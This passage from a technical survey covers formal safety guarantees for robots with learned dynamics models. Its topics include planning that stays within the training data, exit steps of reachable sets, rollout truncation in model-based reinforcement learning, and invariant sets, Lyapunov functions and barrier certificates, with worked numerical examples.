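| Two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

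For the two-dimensional system, Knuth and colleagues drew 9,000 recordings from an L-shaped region, so the shortest route between its two arms crosses states without data. The worst error for this system was 93 percent of the bound. For the quadrotor, it was far smaller than the bound, although the paper gives the value as 0.008 in the results table and 0.011 in the text. The 500 collision-free quadrotor runs therefore had a large safety margin.

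The arm's error came much closer to the bound when it moved from below a table to above it. With a separate model trained on 15,266 recordings, the worst error over 20 runs was 0.107, against a bound of 0.111. The arm's collision check was also weaker than the theorem requires, because it tested only random configurations within ε of the plan and could have missed an obstacle between them.

Restricting the planner to D also changed the planning time. The average fell from 17 to 4.5 seconds on the two-dimensional system and from 15 minutes to 100 seconds on the quadrotor, because the planner sampled only near the data. On the arm, it rose from 0.17 to 1.55 seconds. The authors suspect the baseline was faster there because it exploited unrealistic predictions outside D.

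### The corrected action

The induction in Theorem 1 applies the error bound at the pair that the controller executes, (yₖ, vₖ), so this pair has to be in D. The planner checks a different pair, (xₖ, uₖ), and its margin of ε is just enough to cover the displacement of the state from xₖ to yₖ. The action also changes, by as much as cₖ, so the executed pair can be as far as

√(ε² + cₖ²)

from the planned one. The planner checks that the machine can perform vₖ, but not that the training data cover it at yₖ.

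The scalar model g(x, u) = 1.2x + u shows how the pair can leave D. If the plant is ε above the planned state, the controller has to lower the action by 1.2ε, so the pair is 1.56ε from the planned pair. Suppose D is a single ball of radius 0.5 and ε is 0.2. The planner accepts a pair 0.3 from the centre, but during execution the pair can be as far as 0.612 from the centre, outside D, where the proof has no error bound.

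The quadrotor's figures suggest that the gap could matter in practice. Near hover, the state changes in one step by about a tenth of the action, so cancelling a displacement of 0.134 along one coordinate would require changing that action by about 1.34, and the recorded actions range only from −1 to 1. The displacements that occurred were at most about 0.01 and needed changes of about 0.1, so the good results do not test the case in which the proof fails.

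The repair is to erode D by √(ε² + cₖ²) instead of ε. A training pair must then lie within r − √(ε² + cₖ²) of the planned pair. In the scalar example, this reduces the permitted distance to the centre from 0.3 to 0.188. The condition L < 1 also no longer guarantees that any margin remains, because cₖ may be larger than r.

### Fewer controls than states

Three of the same authors, Chou, Ozay and Berenson, made this repair in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), which also removes the requirement for as many actions as state variables. The method works in continuous time and reduces errors gradually instead of cancelling them at once. It trains a controller together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which the gap between the actual and the planned trajectory shrinks at a rate λ when the model is exact. Model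 error widens the gap, but the contraction limits how far, so the plant stays in a tube around the plan. The planner calculates the tube's radius at each moment and erodes D by that radius plus the largest possible feedback action.

Their proof that the plant stays in D uses the tube, but the tube's formula assumes that the plant is in D. A first-exit argument removes this circularity if the erosion leaves some margin. If the executed pair did leave D, the error bound would apply and the tube would be valid up to the first exit. The pair would then still be strictly inside D at the moment of exit, which is a contradiction.

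They also replace the single number ε with a local bound that is smaller near accurate training points. They then compare planners that differ in the bound they use and in whether they stay in D, which separates the effect of D from that of the error bound. This was not possible in the 2020 experiments. The table counts the tasks in which the plant left its computed tube.

| Planner | Car, 50 tasks | Quadrotor, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
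|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in D, local bound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in D, average training error as bound | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Stays in D, largest training error as bound | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any | 6 |
| Ignores D, largest training error as bound | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Ignores D, local bound | 43 | 65 | 9 |

With the same local bound, ignoring D raised failures from 0 to 117 out of 125. The planners that stayed in D but used a bound based only on training error also failed often, because the error can be larger between training points than at them.

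The tube contracts at a net rate of λ minus a term proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the model error. With the constants that Chou and colleagues report for the quadrotor, this rate is 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06, so the guaranteed tube tends to widen as the plan gets longer, and a long enough plan may no longer fit inside D.

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extends the approach to robots that estimate their state from camera images. It bounds the perception error in a trusted domain near the training data and adds the effect of this error to the tube.

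### Noisy recordings and real robots

The Lipschitz estimate fails on noisy data. If a robot performs the same action in the same state twice and ends up in two different places, the slope between the two recordings is infinite, and so is the error bound. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2022) therefore trains a second network to predict the largest error at each state-action pair. It uses extreme value theory to estimate the most this network can underestimate the error anywhere in D, and adds that amount to the network's prediction. The method requires the noise to be bounded.

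Their planner explicitly checks the corrected action. It divides D into a set of states D_x and a set of actions D_u, then keeps the whole tube in D_x and every possible feedback action in D_u. This makes the check simpler, but D now contains every combination of a covered state and a covered action, including combinations nobody recorded. The error bound is valid for those unrecorded combinations only if the samples used to estimate it represent all of D. For a small real quadrotor, the samples came from recorded flights.

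In 60 flights, this quadrotor stayed within its computed tubes. With plans from a baseline that ignored D and the tubes, a safety stop ended every flight because the drone had strayed too far. A wheeled robot completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision, but with a planner that checked only the planned path and not the tube around it, the robot hit barrels in 40 percent of runs. The full planner found no route across a patch of rough ground, even though the recordings used for the error bound included that patch, because the larger errors there made the tubes too wide.

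### Leaving the data for a short time

A planner that must stay in D needs dense data along the whole route. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) argue that robots often have too little data for this, and they let the planner leave D temporarily. They limit the model's error using conformal prediction instead of a Lipschitz constant. This method sets the limit from the model's errors on separate calibration recordings, giving more weight to recordings near the planned pair. The limit is a high quantile of the weighted errors, scaled by a network that predicts the size and direction of the error. The tube usually widens where data are sparse, so the planner keeps farther from obstacles there.

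The method's calculation limits how far it can extrapolate. It reserves a weight of 1 for the unseen pair and treats that pair's error as infinite. For a 95 percent error limit to be finite, the calibration recordings need a total weight of at least 19. Far from all recordings, their weights approach zero, so the error limit becomes infinite and no useful tube exists.

Closer to the data, the guarantee no longer requires membership in D, only a weaker assumption. The probability of failure includes terms for how much the error distribution at the planned pair differs from that at the recordings. These terms depend on f where nobody has measured it, so an engineer has to assume that errors change smoothly enough to keep these terms small. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies similar tools to a world model but again requires the whole tube to stay in a region of the model's internal state space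 that the data cover.

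## Ending the claim when the reachable set leaves the data

The induction requires every enclosure before the final one to lie inside D. If one of them extends beyond D, the proof fails for the full horizon but still holds up to that step, so the verifier can stop there and report a guarantee for fewer steps.

### The exit step

Suppose again that the controller is fixed, so that D is a set of states. The verifier starts with an enclosure R̂₀ that contains X₀ and repeats two operations for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

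1. It tests whether R̂ₜ lies wholly inside D. If not, it stops and records t as the exit step τ.
2. Otherwise, it computes the next widened enclosure, R̂ₜ₊₁, as in the induction.

The enclosure at the exit step is still valid, although part of it lies outside D. The verifier computed R̂_τ from R̂_{τ−1}, which lies inside D, so the error bound covered every state from which the plant could have made that step. An enclosure for step τ + 1 would have to start from states outside D, where the error has no bound. If τ is at least 1, the procedure therefore proves that

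xₜ is in D for t = 0, …, τ − 1, and xₜ is in R̂ₜ for t = 0, …, τ.

If none of the sets R̂₀, …, R̂_τ intersects A, the plant avoids the physical hazards through step τ, though it provably stays inside the data only through step τ − 1.

In the scalar system with g(x) = 0.8x, D = [−2, 2] and ε = 0.5, the enclosures starting from 0 have half-width 1.976 at step 7 and 2.081 at step 8, so the exit step is 8. The plant stays in D through step 7 and avoids the hazard |x| ≥ 3 through step 8.

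Continuing the arithmetic would give a half-width of 2.164 at step 9, and later values would never exceed 2.5. A verifier that ignored the exit would therefore certify that the plant avoids the hazard forever. But under the premises, the plant could be at 2.05 at step 8 and 3.5 at step 9.

### Why a better calculation cannot continue

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can extend its claim past this point using the recordings alone. Take a plant that agrees with all the recordings and passes through a state-action pair with no recording nearby. Make two new plants by adding a smooth bump of height a to the dynamics around that pair in one and subtracting it in the other. Both still agree with every recording, so the verifier receives the same input for both. One step after the bump, their states are 2a apart, and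 a can be arbitrarily large. The verifier must therefore either decline to certify or return a set of infinite width.

A limit on the size and smoothness of the model error also limits the bump, which makes finite enclosures possible. They still have a minimum width, which depends on how later steps change the gap between the two plants. In a linear system that multiplies the state by 0.8 at each step, a gap of 2a shrinks to 2a·0.8ᵏ after k more steps, while a factor of 1.2 would enlarge it.

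Huang and colleagues include the stopping rule in ForeReach, a program that checks a fixed sequence of actions before a robot executes it. ForeReach starts from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and a few recorded transitions of the real robot. The engineer also supplies a Lipschitz bound on the model error. Each recording limits the error at nearby points, and the program intersects these limits. Suppose the recorded error is 0.1 at z = 0 and 0.3 at z = 1, and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. At z = 0.5, the first recording allows errors from −0.15 to 0.35 and the second from 0.05 to 0.55, so the error must lie between 0.05 and 0.35. ForeReach shifts the prediction by the midpoint, 0.2, and widens it by only 0.15 on each side.

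At each step from 0 to T − 1, the program tests whether the current enclosure, combined with the planned action, lies inside a certification domain. It skips the enclosure at step T because it computes nothing from that enclosure. If a test fails, the program returns the exit step but issues no certificate, even for the steps before the exit. This suits the program's purpose, since the robot is supposed to execute the whole sequence.

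In a simulated vehicle with six state variables and 400 recordings, 94.7 percent of the plans that led away from the data ended in a domain exit. The remaining 5.3 percent stayed in the domain, but their enclosures were too wide to rule out a collision. The domain is a convex set around all the recordings, so it can contain gaps in the data, where the enclosures widen without triggering an exit. The program certified 98.3 percent of the safe plans that followed a well-recorded corridor.

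A simpler method, which fits one error bound to all the recordings and applies it everywhere, certified every unsupported plan for a simulated point mass, and half of those plans were unsafe. But ForeReach is only as reliable as the Lipschitz bound it receives. When Huang and colleagues supplied a bound about 32 times too small, the recordings did not contradict it, and the program certified a plan that hit an obstacle.

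### Exits that come from the enclosure

The enclosure can exit D even when the plant cannot, because it may be larger than the set of states the plant can reach. Suppose a verifier evaluates 0.8x as x − 0.2x and bounds the two terms separately. For x between −h and h, it gets the range from −1.2h to 1.2h, because it treats the x in each term as independent. With ε = 0.5 and a start at 0, the half-widths become 0.5, 1.1, 1.82 and 2.684. The exit step falls from 8 to 4, although the system has not changed.

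The plant f(x) = 0.8x + 0.5 satisfies the premises and leaves D at step 8, so better arithmetic cannot move the exit step beyond 8. A simulation with errors of the permitted size can thus show that an exit is possible under the premises. If no simulated trajectory leaves D, an exit may still be possible.

In more than one dimension, the shape of the enclosure causes a similar loss. Consider a model that rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin and reduces its distance from the origin by a fifth at every step. Let ε be 0, let D be the square |x|, |y| ≤ 2, and let X₀ be the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1. Every trajectory moves inwards and stays in D. After one step, the initial square is tilted, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width 1.131. The next step rotates and shrinks this whole box, including the corners that no trajectory reaches, so the enclosing box grows by 13 percent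 per step and leaves D at step 6.

Splitting the initial set reduces this loss. If the verifier cuts X₀ into four equal squares and propagates each separately, every box starts with half-width 0.5. The boxes still grow by 13 percent per step, but their centres move towards the origin, and they first leave D at step 11. Halving each side of a d-dimensional set produces 2ᵈ pieces, so in high dimensions a verifier can split only a few of the variables.

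Splitting the initial set also shows which starting points limit the claim. In the scalar system with ε = 0.5, the full initial set [−1, 1] has exit step 5. Its middle half, [−0.5, 0.5], has exit step 7, and the outer quarters have exit step 5. The guarantee for all of [−1, 1] does not improve, because it lasts only until the first piece exits. But an engineer who can start the system within 0.5 of the origin gets a guarantee that lasts two steps longer.

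A third option is to use a shape that fits the reachable set more closely. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, represent an enclosure as a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus a small box for the remaining error. A linear function can represent a tilted square exactly. Nonlinear terms still enlarge the box, and Shen and Chou note that this error can accumulate over long horizons.

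### Motion between samples

Many controllers measure the state at fixed intervals and hold their action constant in between. A trolley at 1.9 metres that moves outwards at 1 metre per second may receive a command to accelerate inwards at 2 metres per second squared for one second. Its position after s seconds is 1.9 + s − s². It is at 1.9 metres at both sample times but reaches 2.15 metres halfway between them. Enclosures computed only at the sample times would miss a collision with a wall at 2.1 metres.

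Whether the excursion also invalidates the error bound depends on what the model predicts. If g maps the state at one sample to the state at the next, ε limits the error of the whole transition, and D only has to contain the state and action when the transition starts. The induction is still valid, and the verifier only needs a separate check for hazards between samples. For example, a trolley that never exceeds speed v stays within vδ/2 of the nearer of two positions sampled δ seconds apart, so the verifier can enlarge every obstacle by that distance.

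If g instead predicts the rate of change of the state, the error bound has to hold at every moment, so the verifier needs an enclosure for the whole interval that lies entirely inside D. Shen and Chou compute such enclosures for systems whose controller holds its action constant. They approximate the solution of the differential equation by a polynomial and guess a box to contain the remaining error. Then they insert the polynomial and the box into the integral form of the equation. If the resulting error fits inside the guessed box, the enclosure is valid for the whole interval. Otherwise, they enlarge the box and try again.

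With such a model, the claim no longer extends one step past the last enclosure inside D. If the enclosure for an interval extends outside D, the plant may leave D partway through the interval, after which its velocity has no limit. The claim must therefore end at the start of that interval. Using shorter intervals lets the verifier end the claim closer to the actual exit.

### Reaching the target before the claim ends

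For a reach-avoid problem, the whole enclosure must have entered the target by the last valid step.

For example, suppose a cart starts at 0 and its model predicts that it moves forward 1 metre per step, so g(x) = x + 1. If ε is 0.1 and D is [0, 5.8], the enclosure at step t is [0.9t, 1.1t]. The enclosure is [4.5, 5.5] at step 5, which lies inside D, but [5.4, 6.6] at step 6, which extends past 5.8, so the exit step is 6.

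| Target | First enclosure wholly inside the target | What the verifier can prove |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 4 | step 5, [4.5, 5.5] | arrival by step 5, inside D |
| x ≥ 5 | step 6, [5.4, 6.6] | arrival by step 6, possibly outside D |
| x ≥ 6 | step 7, [6.3, 7.7] | nothing, because step 7 is after the exit step |

The second result is sufficient only if the cart, like the drone in the earlier example, merely has to touch the target.

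### A number or a verdict

Counting an exit as a violation uses the same inclusion test. If the system must stay in D through a deadline T, the verdict is "yes" when the exit step τ is greater than T and "no" otherwise. For the scalar system started at 0, the verdict is "yes" for T = 7 and "no" for T = 8 and T = 100. The exit step is more informative than a single verdict because an engineer can use it to derive the verdict for any deadline.

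A guarantee for 8 steps is useful only if the machine can do something safe before they run out, such as braking to a halt. The limit also causes a problem when an engineer searches for a controller automatically. If the search accepts any controller whose enclosures miss all obstacles up to the exit step, a controller that drives the system out of D immediately may pass, because so few steps are checked for collisions. The engineer therefore has to require a minimum horizon or treat the exit as a failure.

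### Renewing the claim while the machine runs

If a machine can measure its state, the verifier can start again at each step from a small set around the measured state and compute a new exit step. Shen and Chou's planner similarly computes new reachable sets from the current state every time it replans.

How much renewal helps depends on the plant. If the scalar plant matches the model, it stays at 0 and each renewal provides another 8 steps, so the guarantee never runs out, although it never extends more than 8 steps ahead. If the plant is f(x) = 0.8x + 0.5, the first calculation gives an exit step of 8, the next gives 7 from the new position, and so on down to 1. The plant leaves D at step 8, the earliest exit the first calculation allowed.

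Renewal can fail even with a perfect model and a controller that is free to choose its actions. Suppose a car at position 0 moves at 3 metres per step and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. The data end at 5.5 metres, and the planner looks two steps ahead. If the car brakes as hard as possible, it reaches 3 metres and then 5, so the planner finds a valid plan. One step later, the car is at 3 metres with speed 2. Its next positions are 5 and at least 6, so no valid two-step plan exists. The first claim was correct for the two steps it covered, but the car was already going too fast to stop before 5.5 metres.

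*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for planners that use a neural network as their model. A planner has recursive feasibility if the existence of a valid plan now guarantees one at every later step. Limiting the states over the next N steps does not ensure this, because the old plan covers only N − 1 of the steps that the new plan needs. Requiring the plan to end in an invariant set, where the system can stay indefinitely, solves the problem. For the car, this set could be the states in which it has stopped inside the data.

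### Cutting rollouts short during learning

Reinforcement learning uses a similar stopping rule for a different purpose. Many algorithms train a controller on rollouts, which are trajectories simulated with a learned model. Long rollouts provide more varied experience but accumulate errors that the controller can learn to exploit.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) presents MACURA, an algorithm that starts rollouts from recorded states and stops each one after 10 steps, or earlier if an ensemble of networks disagrees by more than a threshold. MACURA checks the disagreement at the current state and action before storing the next state, so the last stored state may lie in an uncertain region, but the model predicted it from a trusted one. Similarly, a verifier computes the enclosure at the exit step from a set inside D.

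On simulated walking and running tasks, MACURA usually learned faster than two earlier methods that also train on model rollouts, especially with the most complex robots. On the humanoid robot, a threshold so strict that it stopped rollouts too early also made training unstable, probably because the rollouts became too similar to one another.

The theory behind MACURA bounds the loss in performance until either the plant or the model leaves the trusted region. The algorithm cannot detect when the plant would leave, so it uses the model's exit time. This relies on the two trajectories staying close, which a safety proof cannot assume.

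A successor, Infoprop, adds a limit on the uncertainty accumulated over the whole rollout. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) report rollouts of up to 100 steps whose states stayed close to the distribution seen in the real environment. Training with these rollouts was again unstable on the humanoid.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the rule to training the model itself. For a four-legged robot, the rule cut the number of simulated steps by 72 percent compared with a fixed length of 32, and lowered the prediction error over 32 steps from 0.314 to 0.288. A fixed length of 8 cut the steps almost as much and lowered the 32-step error further, to 0.274, but had a higher error over 160 steps. Their rule always runs at least four steps, however uncertain the model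 is.

These methods improve learning but do not prove safety. They follow individual simulated trajectories instead of enclosing every possible one, and disagreement among networks does not bound their error.

The effect of ending a rollout also depends on what the algorithm assumes about later rewards. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes termination, after which all rewards are zero, from truncation, after which the task continues. When its algorithm truncates a rollout because of uncertainty, it adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so it doesn't penalize leaving the data. These estimates tend to be too high, but longer rollouts reduce their influence. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. The paper's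 rollouts typically last between 64 and 512 steps.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, turn the exit into a failure instead. They train a safety filter that receives a reward of 1 for each step in the region that is both safe and certain. Leaving it ends the rollout with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If Q is the filter's expected discounted total, the expected number of steps before it leaves is at least

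log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2).

For γ = 0.99 and Q = 50, this is about 138 steps. It is an average over the model's rollouts, whereas the horizon from the exit step holds for every trajectory of the plant if the error bound is correct.

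## Invariant sets inside the data for a fixed controller

A safety guarantee that holds only up to the exit step cannot cover a machine that runs for months. Computing more enclosures doesn't help, because they can cover only finitely many steps. A forward-invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once inside, removes this limit. If the set lies inside D and contains no physically unsafe state, checking that every state in it remains in it after one step proves safety for all time for every trajectory that starts there.

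### One step for all time

Let S be a set of states. The verifier checks three conditions:

1. S lies inside D.
2. S does not intersect A.
3. For every x in S, every point within ε of g(x) is also in S.

The proof uses the same induction as for enclosures, with S replacing the whole sequence. If the plant is in S at one step, it is in S at the next, so a plant that starts in S stays there forever.

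The claim concerns only the avoid condition. A drone that has to hover at its target needs an invariant set that also lies inside the target.

In the scalar system, with g(x) = 0.8x and D = [−2, 2], take S = [−r, r]. From a state in S, the plant can get no farther from zero than 0.8r + ε, so S is invariant when

0.8r + ε ≤ r, or equivalently r ≥ 5ε.

S also has to fit in D, so r can be at most 2. Both conditions can hold exactly when ε ≤ 0.4.

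| ε | Values of r that work | Claim for a start at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 2 | safe for all time |
| 0.3 | 1.5 to 2 | safe for all time |
| 0.4 | 2 only | safe for all time |
| 0.5 | none | safe through step 8 |

For ε = 0.1, the machine may start anywhere in the largest interval, and every trajectory from D approaches the smallest, [−0.5, 0.5].

For ε = 0.5, no other shape of set would work either. A constant error of 0.5 drives the state from any starting point in D towards 2.5, and so eventually out of D. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015) restates the general result that, for stable linear systems with bounded inputs, the reachable sets grow towards a limit that every invariant set contains. Here the limit is [−2.5, 2.5], which is larger than D.

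Shrinking the allowed region lowers the largest error ε for which the proof works. With the wall at x = 1 from the earlier example, r must be below 1 and ε below 0.2. If the recordings cover only actions up to 0.5, D_π is [−1.25, 1.25] and ε can be at most 0.25.

### Entering an invariant set after a finite run

The system can start outside an invariant set. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) point out in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* that a safety claim extends to infinite time if the system is certain to enter one. The verifier computes enclosures until one lies wholly inside S. If all earlier enclosures lie inside D and miss A, the system is safe on the way to S and remains safe afterwards.

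Suppose ε is 0.1, an engineer has verified only the interval [−1, 1], and the system starts in [1.5, 2]. Rounded to two decimals, the enclosures for the first five steps are [1.1, 1.7], [0.78, 1.46], [0.52, 1.27], [0.32, 1.11] and [0.16, 0.99]. The fifth lies inside [−1, 1], so five reachability steps and one invariance check cover all time.

This combination is useful because invariant sets are easiest to find near a state where the machine comes to rest, while reachability calculations can cover the machine's path there from farther away. However, the run must enter S before the exit step.

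### A quick test with fixed points

An engineer can often rule out an invariant set before searching for one. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that maps a non-empty compact convex set into itself has a fixed point there. Compact means closed and bounded, and convex means that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If S is such a set and is invariant, it therefore contains a state x* with

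g(x*) = x*.

The engineer solves g(x) = x to find the fixed points. If none lies inside D and outside A, no box or ellipsoid in that region can be invariant. The cart with g(x) = x + 1 has no fixed point, so it can be shown to stay inside its data only for a finite number of steps.

The error bound makes the test stricter. S must contain every point within ε of x* and every state the plant could reach from those points. The engineer can therefore simulate g from x*, adding an outward error of size ε at every step. If the simulation leaves D, no invariant set inside D contains x*. In the scalar system, the only fixed point is 0, and for ε = 0.5 the simulation leaves D at step 8.

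Passing the test does little to show that the state will stay inside the data. For example, the model g(x) = 1.2x has a fixed point at 0, but any error, however small, pushes the state away from it, and the distance then grows. If a model fails the test, it has no convex invariant set inside the data, but it may have one of another shape. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a model that includes its position has no fixed point, yet the aircraft may circle forever inside a ring of recorded states.

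### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at a resting state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step of the closed loop. A trajectory that starts in a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some level ρ, therefore stays in it. The usual method is to look for the largest sublevel set that fits in a given region.

The inputs are the closed loop, the region, and a form for V, such as a quadratic or a neural network with adjustable weights. The verifier checks that V falls everywhere in the region, then sets ρ to the smallest value of V on the region's edge.

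*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in this method. First, it requires V to fall even at states outside the final sublevel set, although it guarantees nothing about those states. Second, the resulting set may not be invariant. A neural V can also have low values in a separate area outside the region, and in discrete time the system can jump there in one step. V then falls as required, but the system leaves the region. This cannot happen with a quadratic V, because its low values all lie in one connected area.

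Yang and colleagues include the exit in the condition itself. They choose a box B around the resting state, and for every x in B they require that

V falls by at least a fixed fraction and the next state is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The invariant set is the part of B where V < ρ. Leaving the box now counts as a violation for every state in this set, just as leaving D does in the augmented problem. The set can also be larger than with the older method. In one of their examples, the system moves a tenth of the way towards the origin at every step, V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is a square. The new condition certifies the whole square, while the older method certifies only the largest disc inside it, which has 79 percent of the area.

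Yang and colleagues check the condition with alpha-beta-CROWN, the bounding tool that Li and colleagues describe, and use bisection to find the largest ρ that passes. The earlier *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) used a slower exact solver, which either certified the condition or returned counterexamples for improving the controller and V. Yang and colleagues instead find violations during training with a search that needs little computation, and run the full verifier only at the end. They obtained certified neural controllers for a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor, and these controllers do not observe the full state of the system.

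Their dynamics were known, and B was a box they chose. With a learned model, D replaces B, and the next state becomes every point within ε of g(x). The requirement that V fall has to change too, because model error can push the plant away from rest. In the scalar system with V = x² and ε = 0.1, V is certain to fall only when |x| is greater than 0.5. A workable condition for every x in D is that

every point x′ within ε of g(x) is in D and has V(x′) < ρ, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

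This proves that the plant stays in the set, but not that it settles at the resting state.

The search can fail because the chosen form of V is too simple or because the verifier runs out of time. It can also fail because of the shape of D. For example, if the recordings follow a narrow curved corridor, a bowl-shaped V may have no useful sublevel set inside the corridor.

### Boxes and slanted boxes

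In continuous time, a trajectory has to cross the edge of a set to leave it. By Nagumo's theorem, a closed set is invariant if the velocity at every edge point points inwards or along the edge, provided the velocity doesn't change too abruptly between neighbouring states. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and only one component of the velocity matters on each.

Harapanahalli and colleagues check these faces for systems with a neural controller. They enclose the controller's output over each face between two parallel affine functions and combine these with interval bounds on the plant's equations. The affine functions preserve much of how the controller counteracts the motion. The box is invariant if no velocity on any face points outwards. Their method allows a bounded disturbance, which could represent the model error.

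Upright boxes fail as invariant sets for almost any machine whose state includes a position p and its velocity v. On the face where p is largest, v must not be positive, or p would increase further. On the opposite face, v must not be negative. An upright box contains the same range of velocities on both faces, so the only velocity it could contain is v = 0.

A slanted box, or parallelotope, can combine high positions with velocities that reduce them. Harapanahalli and colleagues choose the slant from the linearized motion near the resting state. They then compute a family of invariant boxes from a single one by treating its lower and upper corners as the state of a larger system. Simulating this system forwards gives progressively smaller invariant boxes, and simulating it backwards gives larger ones until the check fails. The scalar system has a similar family. For ε = 0.1, the rule r →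 0.8r + 0.1 takes r from 2 to 1.7, then to 1.46, and on towards 0.5.

A failed check is inconclusive, because the interval bounds may be too loose. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) gives an exact test for known linear systems with ReLU controllers. Such a controller divides the state space, and therefore each face of the set, into pieces on which the velocity is an affine function of the state. The largest outward velocity on each piece of a face occurs at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether the set is invariant. The number of pieces in the state space rises steeply with the size of the network, but only those that touch the edge of the set need checking.

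Their sets can exclude obstacles, and an engineer could exclude gaps in the data the same way. The test should also extend to a ReLU network that predicts velocities, since combining it with a ReLU controller again gives affine pieces. On each face, the predicted velocity would need an inward component of at least ε.

In discrete time, the verifier must bound g over the whole box and check that the bound, widened by ε, lies inside the box. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, use such a one-step check to train a controller until it makes a given non-convex set invariant. They tested it on known dynamics. They warn that some sets cannot be made invariant by any controller, and say it is unclear how to construct a suitable set for learned dynamics.

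The engineer must also check that the box lies inside D. If D is a union of balls of radius r around training points, one way is to cut the box into small cells and check each cell. A cell lies inside D if the distance from its centre to some training point, plus half the cell's diagonal, is at most r.

### Barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function requires a resting state, which many tasks do not have. A barrier certificate only separates the states the system can reach from those it must avoid. In continuous time it is a function b such that

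- b(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- b(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- b decreases along the motion wherever b(x) = 0.

A trajectory that starts where b ≤ 0 cannot cross to where b > 0, because b would have to rise through zero.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) checks the third condition only inside a state space chosen in advance. If D is used as this state space, a certificate can be valid even though trajectories leave D. Suppose D is [−2, 2], the state starts in [−1, 0] and moves right at speed 1, and the states from −2 to −1.5 are unsafe. The function b(x) = −x − 1.2 meets all three conditions, yet every trajectory leaves D at x = 2.

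The engineer therefore has to treat the edge of D as unsafe too, which rules out the function above because b(2) = −3.2. To allow for model error, the third condition also needs the same margin as the strict inward condition on the edge of D. Wherever b(x) = 0, the component of the predicted velocity towards lower b has to exceed ε.

The usual way to find such functions is a loop between a learner and a verifier. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses one for discrete-time systems. The learner trains a network to classify states as inside or outside a candidate invariant set. The verifier then searches for a state inside the set whose successor is outside, an initial state outside the set, or an unsafe state inside it. It adds any counterexample to the classifier's training data, and the loop repeats. If an exact search finds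 no counterexample, the set is proved to be invariant.

Chung and Kousik describe how such loops can get stuck when correcting the network at one point creates a violation at another. Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid separate counterexamples by computing bounds on b over whole sets of states during training. The training loss is zero only if these bounds prove all three conditions, so training and verification finish together.

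As Jouret and colleagues note, a failed search doesn't show whether a certificate exists. Lechner and colleagues' algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it runs out of time, but this means only that it found no invariant set.

### Sets that the system leaves and re-enters

The system may leave S temporarily as long as it stays in D, avoids A and returns. The earlier model rotates the state by 45 degrees and reduces its distance from the origin by a fifth, and D is the square |x|, |y| ≤ 2. A smaller square with half-width r is not invariant, because one step moves its corners onto the axes at distance 1.131r from the origin, outside the square. No slanted box centred on the origin is invariant either. But two steps rotate the square by 90 degrees and shrink it to half-width 0.64r, so it fits inside the original.

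Model error adds at most 0.8ε + ε = 1.8ε over the two steps. The plant therefore returns to the square and stays in D meanwhile if

0.64r + 1.8ε ≤ r and 1.131r + ε ≤ 2.

For ε = 0.1, every r from 0.5 to 1.67 works.

In general, the verifier starts with R̂₀ = S and computes widened enclosures. If R̂ₖ lies inside S, and R̂₀, …, R̂ₖ₋₁ all lie inside D and miss A, the plant is safe for all time. The union of these k enclosures is a forward-invariant set, and the engineer did not have to guess its shape. The method fails if the enclosures are too loose for any R̂ₖ to fit inside S. In the rotating system, upright boxes grow at every step, so the verifier has to bound two steps as a single function or use shapes that can tilt.

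Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026) develop the idea for continuous time in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*. They call a set τ-recurrent if every trajectory that starts in it keeps returning at intervals of at most τ. They prove that a compact set is τ-recurrent if the trajectory from each of its points returns at least once within τ.

They also limit how far the system can stray between returns. Let F be its greatest speed in S, and let L limit how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. The distance from S is then at most

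F(e^{Lτ} − 1)/L.

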